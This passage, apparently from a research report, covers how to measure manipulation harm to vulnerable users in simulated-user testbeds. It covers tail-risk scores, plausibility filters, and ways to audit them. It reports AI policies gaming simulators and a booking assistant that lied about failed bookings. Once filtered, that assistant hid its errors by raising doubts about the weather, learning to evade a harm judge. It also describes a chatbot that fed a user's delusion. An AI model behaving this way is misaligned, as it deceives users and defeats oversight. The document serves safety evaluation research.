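Conditional value at risk comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it as the expected loss once losses reach a level that they exceed only with a small chosen probability. Investors usually set that probability at 10%, 5% or 1%. The formula that the paper introduces for a sample of losses also works for users. If hᵢ is the risk to user i, q is the number of users and a is the share to average over, the score is the smallest value that

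c + (1 / (q · a)) · Σ max(hᵢ − c, 0)

can take as c varies. For model A and the worst-off 5%, the smallest value occurs at c = 1%. The susceptible 2% exceed this by 9 percentage points, so the result is 1% + 0.02 × 9% / 0.05 = 4.6%.

The 1999 definition assumes that losses vary continuously, but users in the example have only two levels of risk. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the definition to cases like this. The choice of share matters little in the example, because A is better for any share below 82%.

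Averaging harm over the worst-off 5% of users works only if researchers know each user's risk. Suppose instead that each simulated user has one conversation, recorded as 1 if it did harm and 0 if it didn't. The worst-off 5% for each model then include everyone that model harmed, so the score is 1.18%/5% = 23.6% for A and 1.09%/5% = 21.8% for B. This divides both population means by the same number, so B stays ahead.

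Researchers therefore need repeated conversations with each user, and having too few causes a different error. If a model has a 10% chance of harming any user in each conversation, and each user has ten conversations, the worst-off 5% will appear to face a risk of about 33% purely by chance. According to *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), accurate averages over the worst outcomes can take many complete runs, each requiring several model calls. The paper proposes allocating more of the budget to the steps that most affect the estimate.

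Researchers already apply the measure to language models, but mostly not to users. *SHARP* (2026) uses it to compare social harms such as bias across prompts. Models with similar average risk had very different tail scores, and Llama 3 405B's was more than four times that of the safest model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier training method that optimises the worst share of a model's responses. A tail average over prompts or responses can't show whether bad responses are spread evenly over all users or fall repeatedly on the same few.

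*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) comes closer to what a testbed needs. It divides people into groups with different preferences and, during training, shifts weight towards the groups the model serves worst.

### When a small group decides the score

A worst-group score gets worse when researchers divide users into smaller groups. Suppose a test has 20 groups of 50 simulated users, and the model's true rate of harm is 10% in every group. Chance alone will raise the worst group's measured rate to 18% or 19% on average.

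A related problem arises in training, where a model can memorise the few examples it has of a rare group. To counter this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples and C is a constant chosen by experiment. The amount added for a group with 25 examples was therefore ten times the amount for a group with 2,500. On the bird photographs, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, small groups did better but large ones did worse. A testbed could similarly use the upper end of each group's confidence interval, which would give developers a reason to test small groups more thoroughly.

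A single simulator artifact can also determine a worst-group score. Suppose a group makes up 0.05% of users, and the simulator plays it so badly that its members give in to anything. Both models then have a worst-group score of 100%, so the score no longer distinguishes them. The population mean rises by only about 0.05 percentage points. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the same weakness in training, where a model given very noisy labels for one group either fits the noise or never does as well on that group as on the others.

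A lenient plausibility filter is therefore riskier with a worst-group score than with a mean, because any artifact it keeps may determine the result. Researchers could require evidence from real people before letting a group set the score. They could also cap the weights. If susceptible users and the badly simulated group both have a weight of 10, the artifact adds about 0.4 percentage points to model A's score. Conditional value at risk has a built-in cap. Averaging over the worst-off 5% is the same as choosing the most pessimistic weights when nobody may count more than 20 times as much as in the population mean. With that cap, the artifact adds one percentage point.

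Caps also limit a problem with training on weighted data. Sagawa and colleagues weighted groups in proportion to their rarity, which helped on two image tasks. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because training concentrated on the rarest group and neglected others. Training directly on the worst group raised it to 77.7%.

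The simplest precaution is to publish each group's result alongside any combined score. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, recommend this after testing financial and health advice from three leading chatbots. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, and a language model rated the safety of the advice from 1 to 7. The same advice scored about 5 when the model was given no information about the user and about 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable.

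The advice improved when the question included up to five facts about the user, but for highly vulnerable users it was still about a point less safe than a rater who hadn't seen the profile would have assumed. Nobody checked the ratings against experts' judgements, and each topic had only three profiles per level of vulnerability, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

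A developer with separate results still needs a way to choose which model to release. The developer could choose the model with the lowest population mean among those that keep every group below a fixed limit. With a limit of 15%, that model is A. A limit on average harm alone wouldn't have the same effect. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) makes a similar point about a training method that restricts only the expected cost of a model's replies.

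### People who move between groups

Researchers must define the groups in advance to use either the weighted mean or the worst-group score. Sagawa and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a method that guards against every possible population can optimise for implausible ones. But researchers can't measure results for a group they didn't think of. Additional experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that imperfect groups can still help, at least in image and text classification.

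Vulnerability also depends on the situation. Kempermann and colleagues found that, for users of medium vulnerability, knowing the user's profile lowered the safety rating of health advice by about a point but hardly changed the rating of financial advice. Martin may be easy to influence when his rent is overdue and much harder after payday. If researchers classify him only once, from his profile, they will misjudge him in one of those situations.

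They could instead classify conversations by the user's state at the time, so that Martin counts as vulnerable in some weeks and not in others. Conditional value at risk doesn't require groups, but it still requires a stable risk for each user. Averaging Martin's conversations from before and after payday would hide his worst week.

### Simulated users fit some people worse than others

A test may include a group and still represent it badly. *Lost in Simulation*, the study in which asking simulated users to be less polite changed the difficulty of most tasks, also measured how well they stand in for different people. Participants in four countries used a customer-service agent for 18 shopping tasks, which simulated users had also attempted. The tasks fell into six levels of difficulty. The study calculated a calibration error of

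Σ wᵢ · |Hᵢ − Sᵢ|,

where Hᵢ and Sᵢ are the agent's success rates with human and simulated users at level i, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. The table gives the results for participants aged 18 to 34.

| | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, Standard American English** | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| **United States, African American Vernacular English** | 41.0% | 18.9 |
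| **India** | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| **Nigeria** | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| **Kenya** | 43.5% | 15.6 |

*Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Indian English. Among Americans of all ages, the error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's success rate was 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, although there were only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group.

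Most groups had about 40 participants, who did four tasks each. With so few attempts per level, even a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of roughly five points by chance, so the smaller differences between countries are uncertain. The gap between the two American dialects is larger and is based on more people.

Changing the simulator for all groups reduced the error for some and raised it for others. Asking for less politeness reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving simulated users a typical name and a city from the relevant country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya.

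Nigerian participants in the study asked questions in 4.3% of their turns, compared with 14.5% for young speakers of Standard American English. A plausibility filter with the young Americans as its reference population could wrongly flag the Nigerians' normal behaviour as an artifact. The study doesn't show that a filter would reject any of these groups more often, because it measured whether the agent completed shopping tasks.

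### One threshold or several

If one group's real behaviour gets lower plausibility scores than another's, a single threshold discards a larger share of that group's real exploits. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group, and the minority's real exploits score one standard deviation lower on average than the majority's. A threshold that discards 5% of the majority's real exploits then discards 26% of the minority's.

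Researchers could set a separate threshold for the minority. They could aim for the same 5% miss rate as in the majority. Or they could apply the rule for weighing misses against false alarms to the minority alone. The table shows this when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is one real exploit in ten.

| Threshold for the minority | Real exploits discarded | Artifacts kept |
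|---|---|---|
| **Same as for the majority** | 26% | 9% |
| **From the cost rule** | 8% | 27% |
| **Same miss rate as for the majority** | 5% | 36% |

Both options protect the minority much better than the common threshold but produce more false alarms. The score separates real exploits from artifacts less well in this group, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. If the minority's artifacts also scored one standard deviation lower than the majority's, a separate threshold would discard 5% of real exploits and keep 9% of artifacts, just as in the majority. Researchers therefore need examples of both real exploits and artifacts from each group to know the error rates of a separate threshold.

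Such examples are scarce. Researchers need 59 confirmed exploits to cap the miss rate at 5% for one group. To cap it for six groups with the same overall risk of exceeding the cap, they need 94 from each, or 564 altogether. Few testbeds are likely to have that many. Until more are available, researchers could use a lower threshold for everyone, or hold borderline cases from poorly represented groups for human review.

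Researchers can easily assign simulated users to groups because they write the users' profiles, but real people are harder to classify. *Lost in Simulation* kept only Americans who described their English as mostly one of the two dialects and left out those who spoke a mixture. If each group's threshold is derived from these participants, neither threshold might suit people who switch between dialects.

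### Precedents in law and toxicology

EU consumer law normally judges a commercial practice by its effect on the average consumer, whom Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council (2005) describes as reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Article 5 makes an exception for practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, the law judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group.

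Reporting a manipulation testbed's results separately for susceptible users applies the same idea. But the directive still uses an average, so a practice that works only on the most credulous members of a vulnerable group might pass. The directive is also a test of whether a practice is unfair, so it doesn't specify how many ordinary victims should count as much as one vulnerable victim.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that significantly distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, a disability, or their social or economic circumstances. As the law firm Wiggin quotes it, the ban applies whether this distortion is "the objective, or the effect". The words "or the effect" suggest that a developer can't excuse a policy by saying it wasn't meant to target anyone. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives one of the Commission's examples, a system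 that advertises predatory loans to people in serious financial difficulty who live in poor areas.

The ban might cover Martin because of his unpaid rent, but it doesn't list credulity or emotional dependence on a chatbot, so it could exclude many of the users whom Williams and colleagues call gameable. Like the consumer directive, it offers no way to choose between two models that each harm some people.

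Toxicologists commonly allow for differences in sensitivity between people by dividing the dose that appears safe in a study by ten, so a dose of 50 milligrams a day would become a limit of 5. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* quotes the assumption behind this, that human sensitivity varies within a tenfold range.

Researchers disagree about whether a factor of ten is enough. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in chemical risk assessment* reports that California's environmental agency uses a default of 30, partly to protect children, and that in one analysis, protecting 99% of people with 95% confidence required a factor of about 42. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* argues that ten covers more variation than it seems to, because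 toxicologists start from people who are already among the more sensitive.

Researchers can't simply apply the toxicologist's factor to manipulation. A toxicologist divides a dose by it, and nobody has an agreed way to measure a dose of flattery or false urgency. Multiplying an ordinary user's rate of harm by ten instead would be arbitrary. For model B, it would predict a 5% rate of harm among susceptible users, when the true rate in the example is 30%.

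## What strict and lenient filtering do in practice

Researchers can apply a plausibility filter to a finished policy's exploits or to the conversations a policy is still learning from. The threshold determines what appears in the report and, if applied during training, also changes how the policy behaves. No published study seems to have compared strict and lenient plausibility filters in a manipulation testbed, so the evidence comes from studies of customer-service agents, writing assistants and filters for something other than plausibility.

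### Filtering results and filtering training data

When a filter only sorts finished results, a strict threshold keeps real exploits out of the report but leaves the policy and the transcripts unchanged. Researchers who keep the transcripts can lower the threshold later, or publish results at two thresholds to show how much the findings depend on the choice. A lenient threshold adds false alarms, which later checks can remove.

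Mistakes in training are harder to undo. With a lenient filter, the policy learns from simulator artifacts, which can crowd out real exploits. Williams and colleagues had their policy imitate the ten best-rated conversations in every 160. Suppose twelve simulated users in a batch give a perfect 10 to a reply that no real person would like, while Martin rates the policy's praise for his betting plan 8.6. The artifacts take all ten places, and the policy learns nothing from Martin. Lenient filtering can cause missed vulnerabilities in training, although it prevents them in evaluation.

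A strict filter would remove those twelve conversations, but it might remove Martin's too. This matters most when developers use simulated users to teach a chatbot to treat people well, for instance by rewarding replies that clinicians approve of. Suppose 2% of the simulated users are susceptible, and the filter keeps 95% of ordinary users' conversations but only 10% of susceptible users'. The susceptible users' share of the training data falls to

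0.02 × 0.10 / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%.

About 71% of batches of 160 conversations would then contain no susceptible user, compared with 4% without the filter. The chatbot would get almost no training on the kind of users it could harm most. A test with the same filter wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would discard the same users.

### Policies that learn the simulator's habits

Changing the simulator after training can show whether a policy has learned something general or only how to handle one simulator. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LOGIGEN* with customer-service agents, which had to talk to a simulated customer and make the right changes to a company's database. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, with a temperature of 0.1 in one training run and 1.0 in another. Temperature controls how random a model's word choice is, so the customer was much more predictable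 in the first run.

The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards during training, and earned them sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high throughout when DeepSeek played the customer. The scores of the agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

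Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent had learned to exploit the simulator, even though its reward depended on the state of the database and not on the customer's approval. They suggest that such an agent can find phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable answers from the customer. A testbed that bases the reward on the user's rating gives the agent more to exploit. However, the experiment compared only two temperatures, and the second customer was another language model rather than a person. The falling score also doesn't show which of the simulator's habits the agent relied on.

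The customer's replies were too much alike, and a plausibility filter might not have helped, because each reply could have looked human on its own. A strict filter could even make the problem worse, though nobody seems to have tested this, because removing unusual replies makes the simulated population more predictable, as a low temperature does.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains from simulated training carry over to real people. They trained copies of a small assistant against different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model further trained on real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants side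 by side, choosing the better reply at each turn.

The assistant trained on role-play scored much higher than the untrained version in conversations with its simulated users. With people, it won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained version, no better than chance, while the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. On a separate benchmark, using a larger model improved results significantly for the fine-tuned simulator but not for the role-playing one. The study measured helpfulness, not manipulation, but it suggests that some of what a policy learns from role-played users would have no effect on real ones.

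Small errors can also add up over a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, found that prompted simulators tend to accept wrong answers or give away the right one, and that policies learn to take advantage of this. They prove a limit on how far a policy's total reward with the simulator can differ from its reward with real users:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R · Σ (H − i) · δᵢ, with i running from 0 to H − 1.

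Here R is the highest reward per turn, H is the number of turns and δᵢ is the mismatch between real and simulated responses at turn i. If the mismatch is the same δ at every turn, the sum is δ · H(H + 1)/2, which is δ for one turn and 55δ for ten. This is a ceiling, so the actual difference may be far smaller. But it means a filter can accept a long conversation in which each response is only slightly off but the outcome is badly wrong.

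### Errors that a policy can exploit

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to judge a simulator by whether a policy can exploit its errors, and not by whether each response looks plausible. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average, they point out, and still fail on a single crucial response that a policy learns to produce again and again. Their aim is to find the simulator M̂ that achieves

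min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where V_π(M) is the expected reward of policy π in the real environment M, and V_π(M̂) is its expected reward in the simulator. The inner step looks for the policy whose real and simulated rewards differ most. The outer step adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference.

Some inaccuracies don't matter by this standard. Dann and colleagues give the example of an environment with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static is less accurate but just as good for training, because the static doesn't affect the reward. In a manipulation testbed, a simulated Martin could write oddly elegant messages, as long as his style doesn't affect the policy's reward. But it would be a serious error if he wrote natural messages and, after eight months without betting, thanked the chatbot for suggesting a bet.

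The proposal also includes a way to search for such errors. Finding the worst policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the simulator's error, as estimated by a second model, the critic. Researchers with a testbed could train one policy to draw the least humanlike responses it can from the simulator, then collect human data on only those situations.

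So far the evidence comes from continuous control tasks, where the method reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Conversations are harder because V_π(M) would be the reward a policy earns from real people, and measuring it would mean letting a manipulative policy talk to them.

The formula also uses averages and treats overestimates and underestimates the same way. In the earlier example with invented ratings, a policy that targeted the 2% of users who were susceptible raised the average rating from 6 to 6.06. A simulator without susceptible users would understate that policy's reward by only 0.06 points, whereas one in which everyone overrated flattery by a point would be off by 1, so the method would correct the flattery error first. Researchers who worry more about missed vulnerabilities would have to calculate the difference separately for susceptible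 users and give more weight to errors that make a harmful policy look ineffective.

### Williams and colleagues' harm filters

In the best-known filtering experiments in a manipulation testbed, Williams and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o-mini as a harm filter. It evaluated the assistant's replies, not the plausibility of the users.

The experiments tested four versions of the filter. In the first, the judge had a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour, and in the second it had a list of principles in the style of a constitution. The third used a cut-off of 2 on a 5-point scale of harm. The score reflected the probability the judge gave each rating, so it could fall between whole numbers. The fourth used the general instruction again, but kept the vetoed conversations in the training data as examples for the policy to avoid.

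Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter was best in every setting, and using the 5-point scale together with the negative examples didn't combine their benefits. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A traveller without a ticket will eventually discover the lie, but may never realise that the policy raised doubts about the weather to hide an error.

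Filtering worked poorly, which surprised Williams and colleagues because the judge vetoed a large share of conversations in most settings. In the booking and risky-advice settings, the judge missed much of the harmful behaviour. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful replies, but the policy still became consistently harmful by learning from borderline cases that passed. Both the policy and the judge were small models by today's standards. A current judge might detect subtler manipulation, but a current policy might also learn subtler ways to get past it.

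Neither the cut-off of 2 nor the success rates have a counterpart on a plausibility scale. But a plausibility filter inside the training loop would influence what the policy learns. An accurate filter would move the policy towards exploits that are more likely to be real, as researchers want. If the filter is inaccurate, the therapy result suggests that a few borderline artifacts could be enough to teach the policy an artificial exploit.

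The fourth version would be a bad model for a plausibility filter. A policy should avoid harmful replies, but a reply isn't bad just because the user seemed odd. If a chatbot responded well to a distressed person whose messages looked artificial, using that conversation as a negative example would teach it to respond worse.

### Repeating an exploit on other simulators

Researchers can gather more evidence about a doubtful exploit before deciding whether to discard it, if the likely benefit justifies the effort. The easiest check is to freeze the policy, keep the user's profile and situation the same, and have an unrelated simulator play the user.

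Phan and colleagues used a similar check on agents they had trained. When they replaced GPT-5.5 with their own simulator as the training user, the agents' average score across nine other user models rose from 26.1 to 29.5. Scores improved with all nine, so the gain is unlikely to depend on the quirks of one simulator.

But the other simulators need to be different enough. The table shows the scores (0 to 100) of two of Suh and colleagues' assistants with five simulated users.

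| User simulator in the test | Assistant trained on simple role-play | Assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple role-play** | 88.5 | 88.7 | 0.2 |
| **Role-play with real opening messages** | 82.9 | 87.5 | 4.6 |
| **Role-play with personas** | 79.8 | 84.8 | 5.0 |
| **Fine-tuned on real conversations** | 72.9 | 82.5 | 9.6 |
| **Fine-tuned on other real conversations** | 73.0 | 82.8 | 9.8 |

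With simple role-play, the two assistants look equally good. The other role-playing simulators show about half the gap seen with simulators fine-tuned on human data. The last row is the most informative, because neither assistant had trained with that simulator, and its data came from a different period and different chatbots. The ranking also matched the study of 283 people, so Suh and colleagues suggest that tests across simulators can replace some tests with people. That agreement is about average quality in writing tasks and may not extend to how rare users respond to manipulation.

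Agreement between simulators may reflect shared errors, such as the excessive agreeableness common to many of them. Suppose a real exploit has a 70% chance of working on a second simulator and an artifact has a 20% chance. A success then multiplies the odds that the exploit is real by 3.5. If one in ten apparent exploits is real, a success raises the probability from 10% to 28%. Successes on three simulators with independent errors would raise it to 83%. But if the three always make the same errors, three successes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 28%.

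Failure on the second simulator is also ambiguous, because the exploit may have been an artifact of the first simulator or the second may be unable to play a susceptible person. If a real exploit has the same 70% chance of working on each new simulator, and the simulators' errors are independent, requiring it to work on three more would keep only 34% of real exploits. The results are more useful if researchers first check that each new simulator can play someone who gives in to other, well-documented kinds of manipulation.

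### Having a person play the user

A clinician or another expert can also play the simulated user instead of a language model. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) chose human role-play because they doubted that a language model could authentically play a person in crisis, especially over a long conversation. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The researcher based the role on published cases and consultations with psychiatrists who had treated similar patients.

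The conversation with GPT-5 Instant ran for 116 turns. The researcher had planned the themes but not the wording, so Lee could react to whatever the chatbot wrote. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious, and was helping Lee keep a log of evidence for his belief.

Nicholls and colleagues then presented this transcript to five models as if it were their own earlier conversation, and added messages about topics like stopping medication or avoiding family. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 without the transcript to 1.50 with the first 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored low overall and responded more safely with the longer history. Anyone who checks an exploit from a long conversation by replaying only the last few messages could therefore wrongly conclude that it works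 or that it doesn't.

Human role-play has a serious weakness as a check on plausibility, because the person playing Lee decides when Lee gives in. The transcript shows how a chatbot behaves with a user whom a human wrote, but it doesn't prove that a real patient would have agreed with the chatbot. It also records only one performance of one character. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, a 2026 study, criticises the adaptive script as less controlled than a fixed one. That objection is fair when comparing chatbots, but the freedom to react is an advantage when checking an exploit, because a fixed script can't show whether the user would have become suspicious.

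Several experts could independently play the same user without knowing which reply the policy had learned to exploit. Researchers could then ask each expert whether any patient they had met might have responded as the simulated user did. A "yes" is more informative than a "no", because clinicians mostly meet people who seek treatment or whose families bring them in, and a man who quietly loses his wages on a chatbot's advice may never see a clinician.

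Experts can also question the simulated user directly, as the professionals who interviewed Li and colleagues' simulated patients did. A record of the simulated user's reasoning would help. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), simulated patients with alcohol problems update ten psychological measures after each message and give a reason for the change. One patient's hopelessness rises from 4 to 5 on a five-point scale because the therapist seemed to ignore his struggle. If Martin's record contained no comparable reason for thanking the chatbot, a reviewer would have grounds for suspicion. A convincing reason would still be weak evidence that his behavior is plausible, because a language model can write one for almost anything.

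### Searching real conversations

The third check is to search records of real conversations for a similar response. Researchers can convert the discarded exchange into an embedding, retrieve the closest real exchanges and read them. The search has to include the assistant's message as well as the user's, or it will mostly find people thanking an assistant that did help.

A match in a similar situation is enough to keep the exploit, as long as reviewers can rule out people who were joking, writing fiction or testing the chatbot.

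The absence of a match is much weaker evidence, because the only relevant conversations are those in which the assistant sent a similar message. Suppose a collection holds a million conversations, but the assistant encouraged a gambler to bet in only 200 of them. If none of those 200 users responded like Martin, as many as 1.5% of gamblers could still respond that way to such encouragement, because finding no cases in n trials gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. That limit assumes that the 200 are typical of gamblers who use chatbots, but they may not be, since people with the most to hide may delete their conversations or refuse to share them.

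The three checks fail for different reasons, so using them together is more useful than repeating any one of them. Logs contain real people but few manipulative assistants. Simulators can be tested against any manipulation but may share the same errors. Experts can judge a new situation, but only based on the people they know. If none of the three provides evidence that the exploit is plausible, discarding it is reasonable, though it may still be real.

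### Testing the filter on real extreme conversations

Researchers can measure how often a filter wrongly discards real people by testing it on extreme conversations that they know are real. Moore and colleagues' excerpts from the chat logs of people who reported harm are one possible source. The filter should keep all of these conversations, so the share it discards estimates its miss rate.

The number of people matters more than the number of excerpts. Suppose a filter discards 88 of 589 excerpts, or 15%. If the excerpts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 18%. But they come from only 18 people, and a filter that rejects one message from a person will tend to reject others from the same person. For n excerpts with an average of m per person and a correlation of ρ between the filter's decisions about the same person, the effective sample size is roughly

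n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the 589 excerpts provide about as much information as 56 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 8–27%. The true uncertainty is even greater because some people contributed far more excerpts than others.

This test probably makes the filter look better than it is, because every user in a testbed is simulated and many plausibility scores are higher for real conversations. At one threshold, the persona score that Zhou and colleagues tested kept 68% of real sessions but only 10% of unmodified simulations. Researchers could partly correct for this by having the simulator retell each real conversation in its own words, keeping the situation and the user's decision the same. If the filter keeps the original but discards the retelling, it is reacting to style, because a real person made that decision.

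The estimate also applies only to people like those in the logs, so a filter that keeps every message from people with delusions may still discard most messages from people who gamble on a chatbot's advice.

### Auditing a random sample of discards

Researchers can estimate the miss rate on the testbed's own cases by checking a random sample of discarded exploits with the methods above. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 exploits, keeps 113, and discards the other 887. Reviewers confirm that 68 of the kept exploits are real. The researchers then check 100 of the discarded exploits at random and find that 4 are real.

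That 4% may sound reassuring, but it suggests that about 35 of the 887 discards are real. The estimated miss rate is the share of all real exploits that the filter discarded:

35 / (35 + 68) ≈ 34%.

With 4 real exploits in a sample of 100 discards, the 95% confidence interval for the share of discards that are real exploits is about 1.1% to 9.9%. That interval implies 10 to 88 missed exploits and a miss rate of 13% to 56%. If the researchers had found none in the sample, the filter could still have missed more than a quarter of the real exploits. Checking 400 discards and finding 16 real exploits would narrow the miss-rate range to roughly 25% to 45%.

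Researchers can reduce the uncertainty with fewer checks by concentrating on the discards where misses are most likely. Suppose 87 of the discards involve users designed to be highly susceptible. The researchers check all 87 and find 24 real exploits, then check 100 of the other 800 and find 1. Scaling that 1 up to all 800 gives an estimate of 8, for a total of 32 missed exploits and a miss rate of 32%. After these 187 checks, the range is about 27% to 50%. Separating the two groups also shows that the filter's errors fall mostly on susceptible users, which can't be seen from the overall rate.

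The reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 90% of real exploits but accept 2% of artifacts, and they judge 4 cases in 100 to be real, the corrected estimates are a true share of about 2.3% and a miss rate of 23% instead of 34%. Researchers can estimate the reviewers' error rates by mixing in cases with known answers. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases the filter discarded, or they may simply agree with it.

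An audit can also show whether the threshold matches how much worse researchers consider a miss than a false alarm. If a miss is twenty times as bad, cases right at the threshold should have about a 4.8% chance of being real exploits. Suppose researchers check the 50 discards closest to the threshold and find 6 real exploits, or 12%. The threshold is then probably too strict, although the confidence interval, about 4.5% to 24%, just includes 4.8%. An average over all discards can't be used for this check, because it includes hundreds of cases that no sensible threshold would keep.

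When the filter selects training data, one audit isn't enough. Each update changes the policy, and the filter may handle its new exploits much better or worse than the old ones. Researchers need to save the discards from each round and audit new samples of them as training continues. If an audit shows that the filter has been removing real exploits, adding those cases to the report won't repair the policy, which has already trained without them. The researchers would have to retrain from an earlier version of the policy with a different threshold.
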